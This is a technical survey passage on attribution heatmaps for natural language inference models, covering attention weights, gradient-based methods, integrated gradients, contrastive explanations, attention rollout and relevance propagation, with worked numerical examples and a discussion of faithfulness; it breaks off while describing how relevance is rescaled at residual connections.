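# Relevancy-propagation heatmaps for natural language inference, and how faithful they are

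## Entailment models, heatmaps and what faithfulness means

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (the neutral label). Neural networks do this well, but they output only a label. Attribution methods try to explain a prediction afterwards by scoring each input token for its part in it, and a heatmap shows those scores as colours over the words. Relevance propagation, one family of these methods, computes the scores by passing the class score backward through the network, layer by layer, until it is distributed over the input tokens. A heatmap is faithful if the words it highlights are the ones that drove the prediction, which is much harder to establish than whether those words look sensible.

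*Generating Token-Level Explanations for Natural Language Inference* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2019) uses a pair with the premise "Children smiling and waving at a camera", the hypothesis "The kids are frowning" and the label contradiction. Most readers would point to *smiling* and *frowning* as the reason, but the contradiction also depends on the *kids* being the same people as the *children*.

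### The task and its data

The three labels come from instructions for crowdworkers. To build the Stanford corpus, SNLI, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, showed workers the caption of a photo without the photo. Each worker wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the photo (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one that was definitely false (contradiction). This gave 570,152 pairs. The contradiction label depends on both sentences describing the same scene. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both are about the same boat, and a sentence about smiling children contradicts one about frowning kids only if they are the same children. When four more annotators labelled each of 56,941 pairs, at least three of the five labels agreed in 98% of cases,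 but all five agreed in only 58%.

SNLI's captions describe simple visible scenes, so Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, collected MNLI, which has 433,000 sentence pairs from ten genres of written and spoken English. They also define the labels more tightly than SNLI does. An entailed hypothesis is necessarily true or appropriate whenever the premise is true, a contradictory one is necessarily false or inappropriate, and a neutral one is neither.

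For *XNLI* (2018), Conneau, Lample and colleagues collected 7,500 new English pairs in the same way and had professionals translate them, so the set exists in 15 languages. They also noticed that in every language, a word for *no*, *not* or *never* is among the two best cues for contradiction. Such a word is a potential shortcut, meaning a cue that predicts the label in the training data without being a valid reason for it. *e-SNLI* (2018), by Camburu and colleagues, adds human highlights to SNLI, which are words that annotators marked as justifying the correct label.

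### From two sentences to three logits

Many NLI classifiers are BERT-type transformers. Google released BERT, a language model, in 2018, and researchers fine-tune it (train it further) on labelled pairs. A tokenizer splits the two sentences into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and joins them into one sequence, with a classification token (CLS) at the front and a separator token (SEP) after each sentence. If every word is one token, the example becomes 14 tokens: CLS, seven for the premise, SEP, four for the hypothesis, SEP. The CLS token doesn't represent a word; the network uses its position to collect information for the final classification.

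The model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, and adds vectors for the token's position and for the sentence it belongs to. This gives one vector $x_i$ per token, and every layer updates all of these vectors. BERT's base version has 12 layers.

Attention is the step that moves information between tokens. The layer multiplies each $x_i$ by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The weight that position $i$ places on position $j$ is

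$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of the query vectors, and position $i$ receives the weighted sum $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$. The weights in each such sum are positive and add up to 1. If the query at *frowning* matches the key at *smiling*, much of the value vector of *smiling* flows into the position of *frowning*, and this is one way in which the network could compare the two. Every layer runs several of these computations side by side with different matrices. They are its heads, and a further matrix mixes their outputs. Base BERT has 12 heads per layer, hence 144 tables of attention weights for a single prediction.

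The layer then adds the result to the vector that went in. This residual connection carries the token's old content past the attention step unchanged, so the attention weights account for only part of the position's new vector. Layer normalisation rescales the sum by subtracting the mean of its entries, dividing by their standard deviation, and applying a learned scale and offset. A small feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately, again with a residual connection and normalisation.

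After the last layer, an output layer takes the vector at CLS and computes three logits, the raw scores of the classes. For example, logits of −1.8 for entailment, −0.4 for neutral and 3.1 for contradiction become probabilities of 0.7%, 2.9% and 96.4%. A heatmap explains the score of one class, called the target class, which need not be the most probable one. In this example, one can also ask which words raised the score for entailment.

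A generative language model has no three-way output layer. The usual workaround is to put the premise, the hypothesis and the possible answers into a prompt and compare the probability the model gives each answer as the continuation. The answers can be label words such as *contradiction*, or letters that stand for them. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) used letters and took the one with the lowest negative log-likelihood as the prediction. It tested base versions of Llama 3.1 (8 to 405 billion parameters) and of three Mistral models. On four of five NLI benchmarks, accuracy was poor with no worked examples in the prompt, rose sharply with one, and levelled off at around ten.

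This changes what attribution has to explain. The target is now the score of a next token, and the instructions and worked examples are part of the input, so a heatmap must assign relevance to them too. Madaan and colleagues also examined 40 of the largest Llama model's MNLI errors, as judged by the dataset's labels, and found some ambiguity in each. People would not agree on the right label for such pairs, or on which words a heatmap should highlight.

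### What a heatmap claims

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) treat a heatmap as a claim that some parts of the input mattered more to the decision than others. This framing is useful because a claim can be false. They also distinguish two properties that earlier work often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what produced the model's prediction.

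Suppose a heatmap for the example colours *smiling* and *frowning* strongly and leaves the rest pale. Suppose also that few photo captions mention frowning, so workers nearly always wrote hypotheses containing *frowning* to be false. A model could learn this and answer contradiction whatever the premise was, even for "A man reads a newspaper". The colour on *smiling* would then be wrong, because the model didn't rely on that word, even though the heatmap would look right to readers.

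In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg construct a related case for a model with two parts, a selector that picks out words and a predictor that sees only those words. In a fictional film review, the reviewer finds a movie about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. The selector, which has learned to imitate human highlights, determines the sentiment from the word *Iran*, then selects *disappointed* because that word will lead the predictor to the same answer. The highlight shows exactly which words the predictor received but hides the word that determined the sentiment.

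Asking people to rate heatmaps cannot expose cases like these. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that someone who already understood how the model decided would not need the heatmap, so a human rating measures plausibility. Correct labels do not help either, because a method should explain wrong predictions as well as right ones. Even a measurable benefit to users is weak evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that colours random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because the nicer-looking heatmaps go with the correct answers, even though the heatmaps would contain no information about how the model works.

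One of their criteria can be tested without a human judge. It treats a method as unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs. This assumes that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. One pair of inputs that violates the criterion is enough to refute a method's faithfulness, but confirming it would require checking a very large number of inputs.

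The criterion is awkward to apply to language because you can't change a word slightly, as you can when brightening an image. Replacing *frowning* with *grinning* turns the example into an entailment. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Zaman and Belinkov, 2022) avoids this problem by using translations of the same sentence as the similar inputs. The assumption that similar inputs should have similar heatmaps can also fail. "The kids are not smiling" means nearly the same as "The kids are frowning", and a model might label both as contradictions, the first only because it contains *not* and the second because the model compared it with the premise. Faithful heatmaps for the two sentences would then differ.

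Heatmaps also assume that different parts of the input contribute independently of each other. Jacovi and Goldberg list this among the field's working assumptions but do not endorse it. The assumption is hard to believe for NLI. Neither *smiling* nor *frowning* contradicts anything by itself, so scoring each word separately divides their joint effect between them, and there is more than one way to divide it.

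Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any method to be strictly faithful, so they propose judging faithfulness by degree. An explanation approximates the model's computation and so loses information, which means it will deviate from the model on some inputs, and a determined critic will find them. A method might be faithful enough for one model and task but useless for another, or trustworthy only in one region of the input space. Jacovi and Goldberg leave open how to measure the degree. On the graded view, a good result for film reviews does not automatically carry over to NLI, so one has to check which model and task the evidence comes from.

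### Why attention weights were not enough

The obvious heatmap for a model with attention shows its attention weights. The model already computes them to make its prediction, and they look like shares of importance. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether the weights can be read that way, mainly on BiLSTMs (recurrent networks that process a sentence in both directions) with one attention layer on top. On SNLI, the models attended over the premise words, using the hypothesis as the query.

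They first ranked the words by attention and by gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word's input. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for the same order and 0 for no relation. On SNLI, the mean $\tau$ was 0.36 for neutral pairs, 0.42 for contradictions and 0.40 for entailments. Between attention and leave-one-out scores, which measure how much deleting a word changes the output, it was 0.43 or 0.44. With a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, agreement between attention and gradients rose to between 0.53 and 0.59.

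They then changed the attention weights of trained models and kept everything else fixed. Shuffling the weights often changed the output very little. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but gave nearly the same prediction, and frequently found them. In one negative film review, the original attention fell on *waste* and an alternative put it on *was*, but the model's score was 0.01 both times. The two heatmaps would lead a reader to different explanations of the same prediction.

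The correlations are weaker evidence against attention for NLI than for the other tasks. Leave-one-out scores agreed considerably better with gradients than with attention on every task except SNLI. A modest $\tau$ on SNLI may therefore reflect problems with the gradient and leave-one-out measures as much as with the attention weights. Jain and Wallace themselves say that gradients are not ground truth.

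Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but criticized the second experiment. They argued that a network computes attention weights with parameters it learned together with all its others, whereas Jain and Wallace had overwritten the weights separately for each input, without showing that any trained model would produce such weights. They added that a second explanation does not refute the first, since attention offers "an explanation; not the explanation".

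So Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to match the original predictions while keeping their attention far from the original's. This worked, but for the same loss of accuracy in matching the predictions, the weights could not move as far as when they were changed one prediction at a time. They then tested the weights by fixing them in a simple network that processes each word without its context. On IMDb film reviews, that network reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with uniform weights and 0.700 with the adversarial ones. The original weights evidently carry information about which words matter. On AG News, however, a model with uniform attention did about as well as one with learned attention (0.960 against 0.964), and attention cannot explain a model's predictions if the model does not need it. All these experiments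 used LSTMs for binary classification. Wiegreffe and Pinter left NLI to future work, and they conceded that their adversarial models should worry anyone who wants the one faithful explanation of a prediction.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Learned attention tends to favour useful words, but that does not mean it faithfully explains a single decision. Jain and Wallace suspected that attention fell short in the BiLSTM because the hidden state at each word already holds information from the other words, so a weight on that position is not a weight on that word alone. There is more reason to doubt attention in a deep transformer such as BERT, which mixes positions again in every layer.

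Attention weights also have no sign. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) point out in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* that a large weight can fall on a word that counts against the predicted class. In their experiments on nine datasets, including SNLI, raw attention was among the worst methods at distinguishing words that support the prediction from words that suppress it, and multiplying attention by its gradient greatly reduced the errors. Serrano and Smith (2019) had earlier found something similar when they removed words in ranked order and checked when the decision flipped. According to *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021), rankings that combined attention with its gradient predicted a word's importance better than attention alone.

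The attention weights also don't depend on the target class. In the example of the smiling children and the frowning kids, all 144 attention tables are the same whether we ask what raised the contradiction score or the entailment score. The gradient of a logit, however, differs between classes and can be positive or negative.

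## Heatmaps from gradients

Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train a network, can also compute how the network's output responds to its input. If $z_c$ is the logit of the target class and $x_i$ is the embedding of token $i$, the gradient $g_i = \nabla_{x_i} z_c$ has one entry per embedding dimension, giving the rate at which the logit changes as the value in that dimension increases. A single backward pass computes the gradients for all tokens. In base BERT each gradient has 768 entries, but a heatmap needs one score per word.

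### Saliency and gradient × input

The simplest score is the size of the gradient, usually called saliency. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, justified it for image classifiers by comparison with a linear model. If a class score is $w \cdot x + b$, the magnitude of each weight measures how much the corresponding pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to a particular input $x^0$ it is approximately so:

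$$z_c(x) \approx z_c(x^0) + \sum_i g_i \cdot (x_i - x_i^0)$$

The gradient therefore replaces the weights. For text, the score of word $i$ is $\lVert g_i \rVert$, which is either the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values) or the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares) of its gradient.

Saliency measures local sensitivity. A high score for *frowning* means that a small change to its embedding would change the contradiction logit a lot, not that *frowning* raised the logit. The score is a norm, so it is never negative, and a word that strongly lowers the logit gets the same strong colour as one that strongly raises it.

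Gradient × input multiplies each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of the embedding and adds up the products:

$$s_i = g_i \cdot x_i = \sum_k g_{ik}\, x_{ik}$$

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) relates this to how people debug linear models, by multiplying each coefficient by the value of its feature. These products add up to the score minus the constant $b$, so each one is exactly what its feature contributes compared with a value of zero. In a deep network, the product only estimates how far the logit would fall if the word's embedding shrank to zero, assuming the slope stays the same all the way. This estimate can be positive or negative, whereas saliency has no sign.

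The extrapolation has trouble even with the simplest interaction between two words. Suppose the contradiction score is $F = s \times f$, where $s$ is 1 if the premise contains *smiling*, $f$ is 1 if the hypothesis contains *frowning*, and both are 0 otherwise. With both words present, $F$ is 1 and both slopes are 1, so gradient × input gives each word a score of 1. Each score is correct by itself, because removing either word would lower $F$ from 1 to 0. But the two scores add up to 2, twice the value of $F$ they are supposed to explain.

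### Where the slope misleads

The gradient can also be zero for a word that matters. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(t)$ is $t$ if $t$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so both saliency and gradient × input give $x$ a score of zero, although setting $x$ to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0. This effect, called saturation, could occur in NLI when the evidence is redundant. If the hypothesis were "The kids are frowning and crying", either word would be enough for a contradiction, and if the logit had levelled off, its gradient with respect to each word would be small.

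Noise causes the opposite problem, a steep slope that doesn't reflect the overall trend. The function $x + 0.01 \sin(1000x)$ stays within 0.01 of the line $x$, but its slope varies between −9 and 11. If a network's score has ripples like these, the gradient at one input reflects the ripple and not the trend. It is unclear how much this affects BERT. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, found that saliency worked much better on BERT than on an LSTM. They suggested that BERT's residual connections make its gradients less noisy, but did not test this hypothesis.

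Even where the model's output is smooth and unsaturated, the gradient describes its behaviour only very close to the input. Replacing or removing *frowning* moves the input far away in embedding space, and the linear approximation may be useless there.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues deal with saturation by averaging the slope over a whole path. They choose a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of information, and move in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input. For input dimension $k$, the attribution is

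$$\mathrm{IG}_k(x) = (x_k - x'_k) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_k}\, d\alpha$$

where $F$ is the output to explain and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In words, it is the distance travelled in that dimension times the average slope along the way. A program approximates the integral by computing the gradient at evenly spaced points and taking the mean.

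On the saturating function, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. Multiplying the average slope of 0.5 by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in the output. Averaging also removes the ripples of the noisy function. For the product of *smiling* and *frowning*, the average slope with respect to each word along the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) is 0.5, so each word gets 0.5 and the total is 1.

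The attributions add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, and users can check the approximation against it. Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the correct value, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model.

Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how that sum is divided among the inputs. Suppose the path first brings in *smiling* and then *frowning*. The output stays at 0 during the first leg and rises to 1 during the second, so *frowning* receives the whole score. In the reverse order, *smiling* receives it. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that every such path satisfies the same axioms as the straight one, with the possible exception of symmetry. Symmetry requires equal scores for two inputs that are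 interchangeable in the function and have equal values. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that only the straight path always meets this requirement.

That is a good reason to choose the straight line over other single paths, but it doesn't determine how to divide a joint effect between inputs. Averaging over all the orders in which the inputs could change from their baseline values to their actual ones, as Shapley values do, also treats interchangeable inputs alike. Sundararajan and colleagues compare the two methods on $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients assign the whole output to $x_1$, the smaller value, while averaging over orders gives each input half. They concede that preferring one of these results seems somewhat subjective. The same choice would arise for an NLI model whose contradiction score depended on the weaker of two cues,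 and their axioms don't settle it.

Integrated gradients measure contribution relative to a baseline, so the result depends on the baseline chosen. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one that carries no signal and that the model scores near zero, such as a black image. For text they use all-zero embeddings. They admit that this is not a valid input, but argue that training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings, so zero is the natural limit of unimportance. Other options are the embedding of a mask or padding token, or the average embedding.

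If the output is a probability, the baseline score can't be near zero for all three NLI labels, because their probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a model gives neutral a probability of 80% when both sentences are blank. If it labels a real pair neutral with 90%, only 10 percentage points are left to distribute over all the words. One could also blank out only the premise. The premise words would then share the difference that the premise made, which would be about zero for a model that answers contradiction whenever the hypothesis contains *frowning*. Either baseline is valid, but readers can't interpret a heatmap without knowing which one was used.

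### One score per word

A gradient has one number per embedding dimension, as does its elementwise product with the embedding, and there are several ways to combine these numbers. Suppose *frowning* has the embedding (2, −1) and the gradient (0.5, 1). The products are then (1, −1).

Adding the products gives 0, and so does taking their mean, which always ranks words in the same order as the sum. Their L2 norm is $\sqrt{1^2 + (-1)^2} = 1.41$. *Frowning* is therefore irrelevant by the sum or mean, but could rank as the most important word in the pair by the L2 norm. The norm discards the sign, so the heatmap can't show whether the word counted for or against contradiction.

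The sum is easier to justify in theory. It is the first-order effect of shrinking the whole embedding to zero, and a sum of zero means that the effects of the two dimensions cancel. The norm of the products has no such interpretation, and it depends on the orientation of the embedding space. In a network whose first layer is an ordinary matrix multiplication, one could rotate all the embeddings and undo the rotation in the matrix without changing any prediction. If the rotation takes the embedding of *frowning* to (2.24, 0), its gradient becomes (0, 1.12). Both products are then 0, so their norm falls from 1.41 to 0, while the L2 norm of the gradient alone remains 1.12. This argument does not carry over exactly to BERT, which normalises the embeddings first.

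The rule that is harder to defend may work better in practice. It did so by a wide margin in Zaman and Belinkov's cross-lingual tests on NLI. Simonyan and colleagues used another rule for images, taking the largest absolute gradient among a pixel's colour channels.

### Logit, probability or loss

The output to explain can be the logit of the target class, its probability, or the training loss. For the logit, only the target class matters. The probability $p_c$ depends on all three logits, and its gradient is

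$$\nabla p_c = p_c \sum_k p_k \left( \nabla z_c - \nabla z_k \right)$$

where $k$ runs over the classes. With the logits from the previous section, the probabilities were 0.7% for entailment, 2.9% for neutral and 96.4% for contradiction. The gradient of the contradiction probability is then approximately

$$0.035\, \nabla z_{\text{con}} - 0.028\, \nabla z_{\text{neu}} - 0.007\, \nabla z_{\text{ent}}$$

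So a heatmap of the probability compares contradiction with the other labels, and gives neutral four times the weight of entailment because neutral is four times as probable. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) re-examined this idea on image classifiers and also concluded that starting from the probability gives a weighted contrast between classes, while starting from the logit does not.

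Simonyan and colleagues regarded this as a drawback when they generated typical images of a class, since a procedure can raise a class's probability just by lowering the scores of the other classes. They used the logits instead. For a heatmap, the dependence on other classes may be desirable. If *frowning* mainly lowers the entailment logit, that is part of why the model predicted contradiction, but a heatmap of the contradiction logit leaves it out.

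The usual loss is $-\log p_c$ for the correct label. Its gradient is $-\nabla p_c / p_c$, so at a given input it ranks the words as the gradient of $p_c$ does, with the sign reversed. When the model is wrong, a heatmap of the top score explains the label the model chose, while a heatmap of the loss explains the correct label. Computing the loss also requires the correct label, so it can't be used for a new, unlabeled sentence pair.

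Bastings and colleagues measured how much such choices matter for sentiment and toxicity classification, but not for NLI. They added texts to the training data in which an artificial token determined the label, verified that the trained models relied on that token, and counted how often each method ranked it first. The table gives their results for BERT with a single such token, on short film-review sentences (SST2), full film reviews (IMDB) and Wikipedia comments (Toxicity).

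| Heatmap | SST2 | IMDB | Toxicity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Gradient of the logit, mean | 41% | 41% | 41% |
| Gradient × input | 29% | 59% | 41% |
| Integrated gradients of the logit, zero baseline | 29% | 59% | 41% |
| Integrated gradients of the logit, padding baseline | 79% | 28% | 36% |
| Integrated gradients of the logit, mask baseline | 71% | 99% | 69% |
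| Integrated gradients of the probability, mask baseline, 100 steps | 48% | 80% | 27% |

The same gradients identified the token almost every time or less than half the time, depending only on how Bastings and colleagues combined the dimensions. For integrated gradients, moving from a zero baseline to a mask baseline raised the SST2 result from 29% to 71%, and switching from the logit to the probability cut it to 48%. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients did no better than gradient × input, despite the extra steps. These figures come from one training run per model, so small differences mean little, but most of the differences here aren't small. In an ordinary SST2 sentence, the word *eastwood* got the highest score of any word from the L2 norm of the gradient, the lowest from gradient × input and a middling one from integrated gradients.

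Bastings and colleagues also report that the choice between logit and probability made a difference only for integrated gradients. This is expected for their two-class models. They describe the probability as a sigmoid of a single score, so its gradient is the score's gradient times a positive number, which leaves the ranking of the words unchanged. With integrated gradients, that number varies along the path, so the ranking can change. This argument doesn't hold for three labels, so their finding doesn't show that the choice is harmless in NLI.

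### Why contradiction rather than entailment

The probability mixes two comparisons in proportions that the model's own confidence determines. To ask why the model preferred contradiction to entailment in particular, one can explain the difference between their logits:

$$\nabla_{x_i} (z_{\text{con}} - z_{\text{ent}}) = \nabla_{x_i} z_{\text{con}} - \nabla_{x_i} z_{\text{ent}}$$

In the earlier example, *frowning* has the embedding (2, −1) and the contradiction gradient (0.5, 1). If its entailment gradient is (−0.5, 0.5), gradient × input is 0 for contradiction and −1.5 for entailment, so the contrastive score is 0 − (−1.5) = 1.5. *Frowning* did not change the contradiction logit, but it favoured contradiction over entailment by lowering the entailment logit. A word like *kids* might raise both logits equally, which would give it a contrastive score of 0.

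For saliency, the order of subtracting and taking the norm matters. The two gradients have L2 norms of 1.12 and 0.71, which differ by 0.41, while the difference between the gradients is (1, 0.5), which has a norm of 1.12. Only the norm of the difference measures how sensitive the preference is, so *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) subtracts the gradients before taking the norm.

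Contrastive gradient scores were developed for language models, which choose the next token from tens of thousands. After "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 predicts *barking*. Ordinary gradient × input usually gives the most weight to the last word before the prediction, which helps explain why the next word ends in *-ing* but not why it is *barking*. When the score is computed for *barking* rather than *crying*, the weight moves to *dog*, and for *barking* rather than *walking*, it moves to *stop*. Contrastive scores should also help with a generative model that does NLI from a prompt. Much of the prompt only makes the model answer with one of the permitted labels, and the contributions of those parts ought to cancel when one label's score is subtracted from another's.

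Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, applied the idea to NLI by removing features instead of subtracting input gradients. They project the network's final vector $h$ onto the direction $w_{\text{con}} - w_{\text{ent}}$, where the $w$ are the output layer's weights for the two classes. The logit difference is $(w_{\text{con}} - w_{\text{ent}}) \cdot h$, so the projection discards everything in $h$ that doesn't separate the two labels. To measure what a word or more abstract feature contributes, they remove it and record how far $p_{\text{con}} / (p_{\text{con}} + p_{\text{ent}})$ falls. This fraction is the sigmoid of the logit difference, so the fall reflects how a full removal changes the quantity whose slope the subtracted gradients give.

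Their main model was RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI. One feature they removed from its final vector was lexical overlap, where all the content words of the hypothesis also occur in the premise. When the model had predicted entailment, the removal lowered entailment's share against neutral by 0.433, but its share against contradiction by only 0.006. The model evidently used overlap to choose entailment over neutral, but hardly at all to choose it over contradiction. This matches its predictions on high-overlap pairs, of which it labelled 29.2% as contradictions and only 6.3% as neutral.

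For negation, Jacovi and colleagues rewrote hypotheses by hand to include a negation without changing their meaning. The negation counted as evidence for contradiction over entailment (0.195) much more than over neutral (0.051). Both results concern features rather than individual words, and overlap in particular is a relation between two sentences, which colouring single words cannot express.

Jacovi and colleagues also masked single words and word pairs in SNLI hypotheses that the model had labelled incorrectly. In one example, the premise describes men in jerseys trying to score a goal, and the hypothesis says men in jerseys are watching a soccer match in a bar. The model answered neutral. Contrasting neutral with entailment highlighted *bar*, which they considered the correct reason to prefer neutral. In most of the examples they print, the highlight without a stated contrast was the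 same as one of the contrastive highlights, usually the one against the correct label. An ordinary heatmap may therefore already reflect a comparison with a particular label, though the reader can't see which one.

It is less certain how often the contrast changes the heatmap. Yin and Neubig had ten graduate students guess which of two words GPT-2 had predicted. The students were right 61.4% of the time with no explanation, 64.0% with gradient × input and 65.6% with its contrastive version, a significant but small gain. Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023), in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, compared the two kinds of explanation on four text-classification datasets, using RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5, and found that they largely agreed. None of these is an NLI dataset, and some agreement is unsurprising in a two-class task like SST2, where whatever raises one score tends to lower the other.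 With three labels, the contrasts can differ more, as they did for lexical overlap on MNLI.

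## Relevancy maps from attention, gradients and propagated relevance

The gradient methods treat the network as a single function from embeddings to a logit. Another approach tracks, layer by layer, how attention moves information between words. The relevancy maps of Hila Chefer, Shir Gur and Lior Wolf do this by combining attention with gradients, building on an older method that uses attention weights alone.

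### Attention rollout

Because the positions in a transformer's upper layers already mix several words, Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the attention weights back to the input words. They reduce each layer to its attention step and residual connection and ignore everything else in it. If $X_l$ holds one vector per position and $W_l$ holds the attention weights averaged over heads, the layer computes

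$$X_{l+1} = X_l + W_l X_l = (W_l + I)\, X_l$$

where the identity matrix $I$ stands for the residual connection. Each row of $W_l + I$ adds up to 2, so Abnar and Zuidema halve it to get $A_l = 0.5\, W_l + 0.5\, I$. Rollout is the product $A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1$ from the last layer to the first, and the heatmap is the row of this product that belongs to CLS.

Multiplying the matrices adds up the contributions of all routes from an input word to the final CLS position. Suppose that after the halving, CLS takes 0.2 of its content from *frowning* in the upper of two layers, and *frowning* takes 0.4 of its content from *smiling* in the lower one. That route adds 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 to the score of *smiling*. Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes the largest flow that could reach each word. Attention flow is much slower because its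 running time grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, while rollout's grows with the square.

They tested both on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural, as after "the key to the cabinets". On 2,000 test sentences, they compared each heatmap with the effect of replacing one word at a time with an unknown-word token. The mean rank correlation was 0.29 for the last layer's raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for attention flow. Raw attention in the first layer reached 0.69, nearly as high as rollout. Much of rollout's benefit therefore comes from relating attention to the input words. On DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, fine-tuned on the film-review sentences of SST2, the correlation with input gradients was only 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for attention flow. Gradients are an uncertain standard,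 but correlations this low mean that rollout and gradients would give a reader quite different explanations.

Like raw attention, rollout gives the same heatmap for every target class, because its calculation doesn't use a label. It also doesn't use the output layer, which comes after the last attention table. Swapping that layer's weights for contradiction and entailment would swap the model's predictions of those two classes but leave the heatmap unchanged. Rollout scores, like attention weights, are also never negative.

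Researchers still use rollout while acknowledging these limits. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses the same half-and-half formula and notes that the result does not depend on which class has the highest logit. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats rollout only as a summary of exchange through attention, not as a description of exactly how the network's hidden states evolve.

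For a generative model, one can make rollout depend on the answer by appending the answer to the prompt and using the attention weights at the answer's position. The heatmaps for *contradiction* and *entailment* could then differ, because the two words attend to the prompt differently, but they still would not reflect the model's probability for either answer. *AtMan* (2023) used this version of rollout as a baseline. On the question-answering dataset SQuAD, it had a mean average precision of 23.1, against 73.7 for AtMan's own method.

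### Propagating relevance from one label

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, make the heatmap depend on the label by propagating relevance backward from the output. They first assign a relevance of 1 to the target class and 0 to every other class. With the labels ordered entailment, neutral, contradiction, the starting vector for contradiction is (0, 0, 1). These values don't depend on the size of the logit, so the target class starts at 1 whether the model's confidence is high or low.

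Relevance then passes backward through every operation in the network. At a layer with inputs $x_j$ and weights $w_{ji}$, output $i$ divides its relevance $R_i$ among the inputs in proportion to what each contributed to it:

$$R_j = \sum_i \frac{x_j w_{ji}}{\sum_{j'} x_{j'} w_{j'i}}\, R_i$$

Suppose three inputs contribute 3, 1 and −2 to an output of 2 that has a relevance of 1. Splitting that relevance in proportion to the contributions gives the inputs 1.5, 0.5 and −1, which add up to 1. The requirement that total relevance stay the same from layer to layer is called conservation.

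Chefer and colleagues modify the rule by including only the non-negative products $x_j w_{ji}$ in both the numerator and the denominator. The three inputs now receive 0.75, 0.25 and 0. These still sum to 1, but the explanation no longer includes the input that lowered the output. Earlier versions of this positive-contribution rule assumed that the values in the network were never negative. BERT's activation function, GELU, can produce negative values, so Chefer and colleagues apply the condition to the product. A negative value with a negative weight therefore counts, because it raises the output.

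### Residual connections and matrix products

Two operations in a transformer combine two computed inputs, rather than one input with fixed weights. The residual connection adds them, and attention multiplies a matrix of attention weights by a matrix of values. A propagation method has to pass relevance back to both inputs, which causes a different problem for each operation.

Under the proportional rule, addition conserves total relevance but can produce very large scores. If the two inputs are 1,000 and −999, their sum is 1, and a relevance of 1 splits into 1,000 and −999. Multiplication doubles the total. Setting either factor to zero would remove the whole product, so the rule gives the full relevance to the attention weights and again to the values. Gradient × input double-counted the joint effect of *smiling* and *frowning* in the same way.

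Chefer and colleagues deal with both problems by rescaling. Let $S$ be the relevance that arrives at the operation, and let $S_u$ and $S_v$ be the totals that the plain rule assigns to the two inputs $u$ and $v$. Each score in $u$ becomes

$$\bar{R}^u_j = R^u_j \cdot \frac{|S_u|}{|S_u| + |S_v|} \cdot \frac{S}{S_u}$$

and the scores in $v$ change in the corresponding way. For a matrix product, $S_u$ and $S_v$ both equal $S$, so each input keeps half. In the residual example, the scores become 0.5003 and 0.4997.

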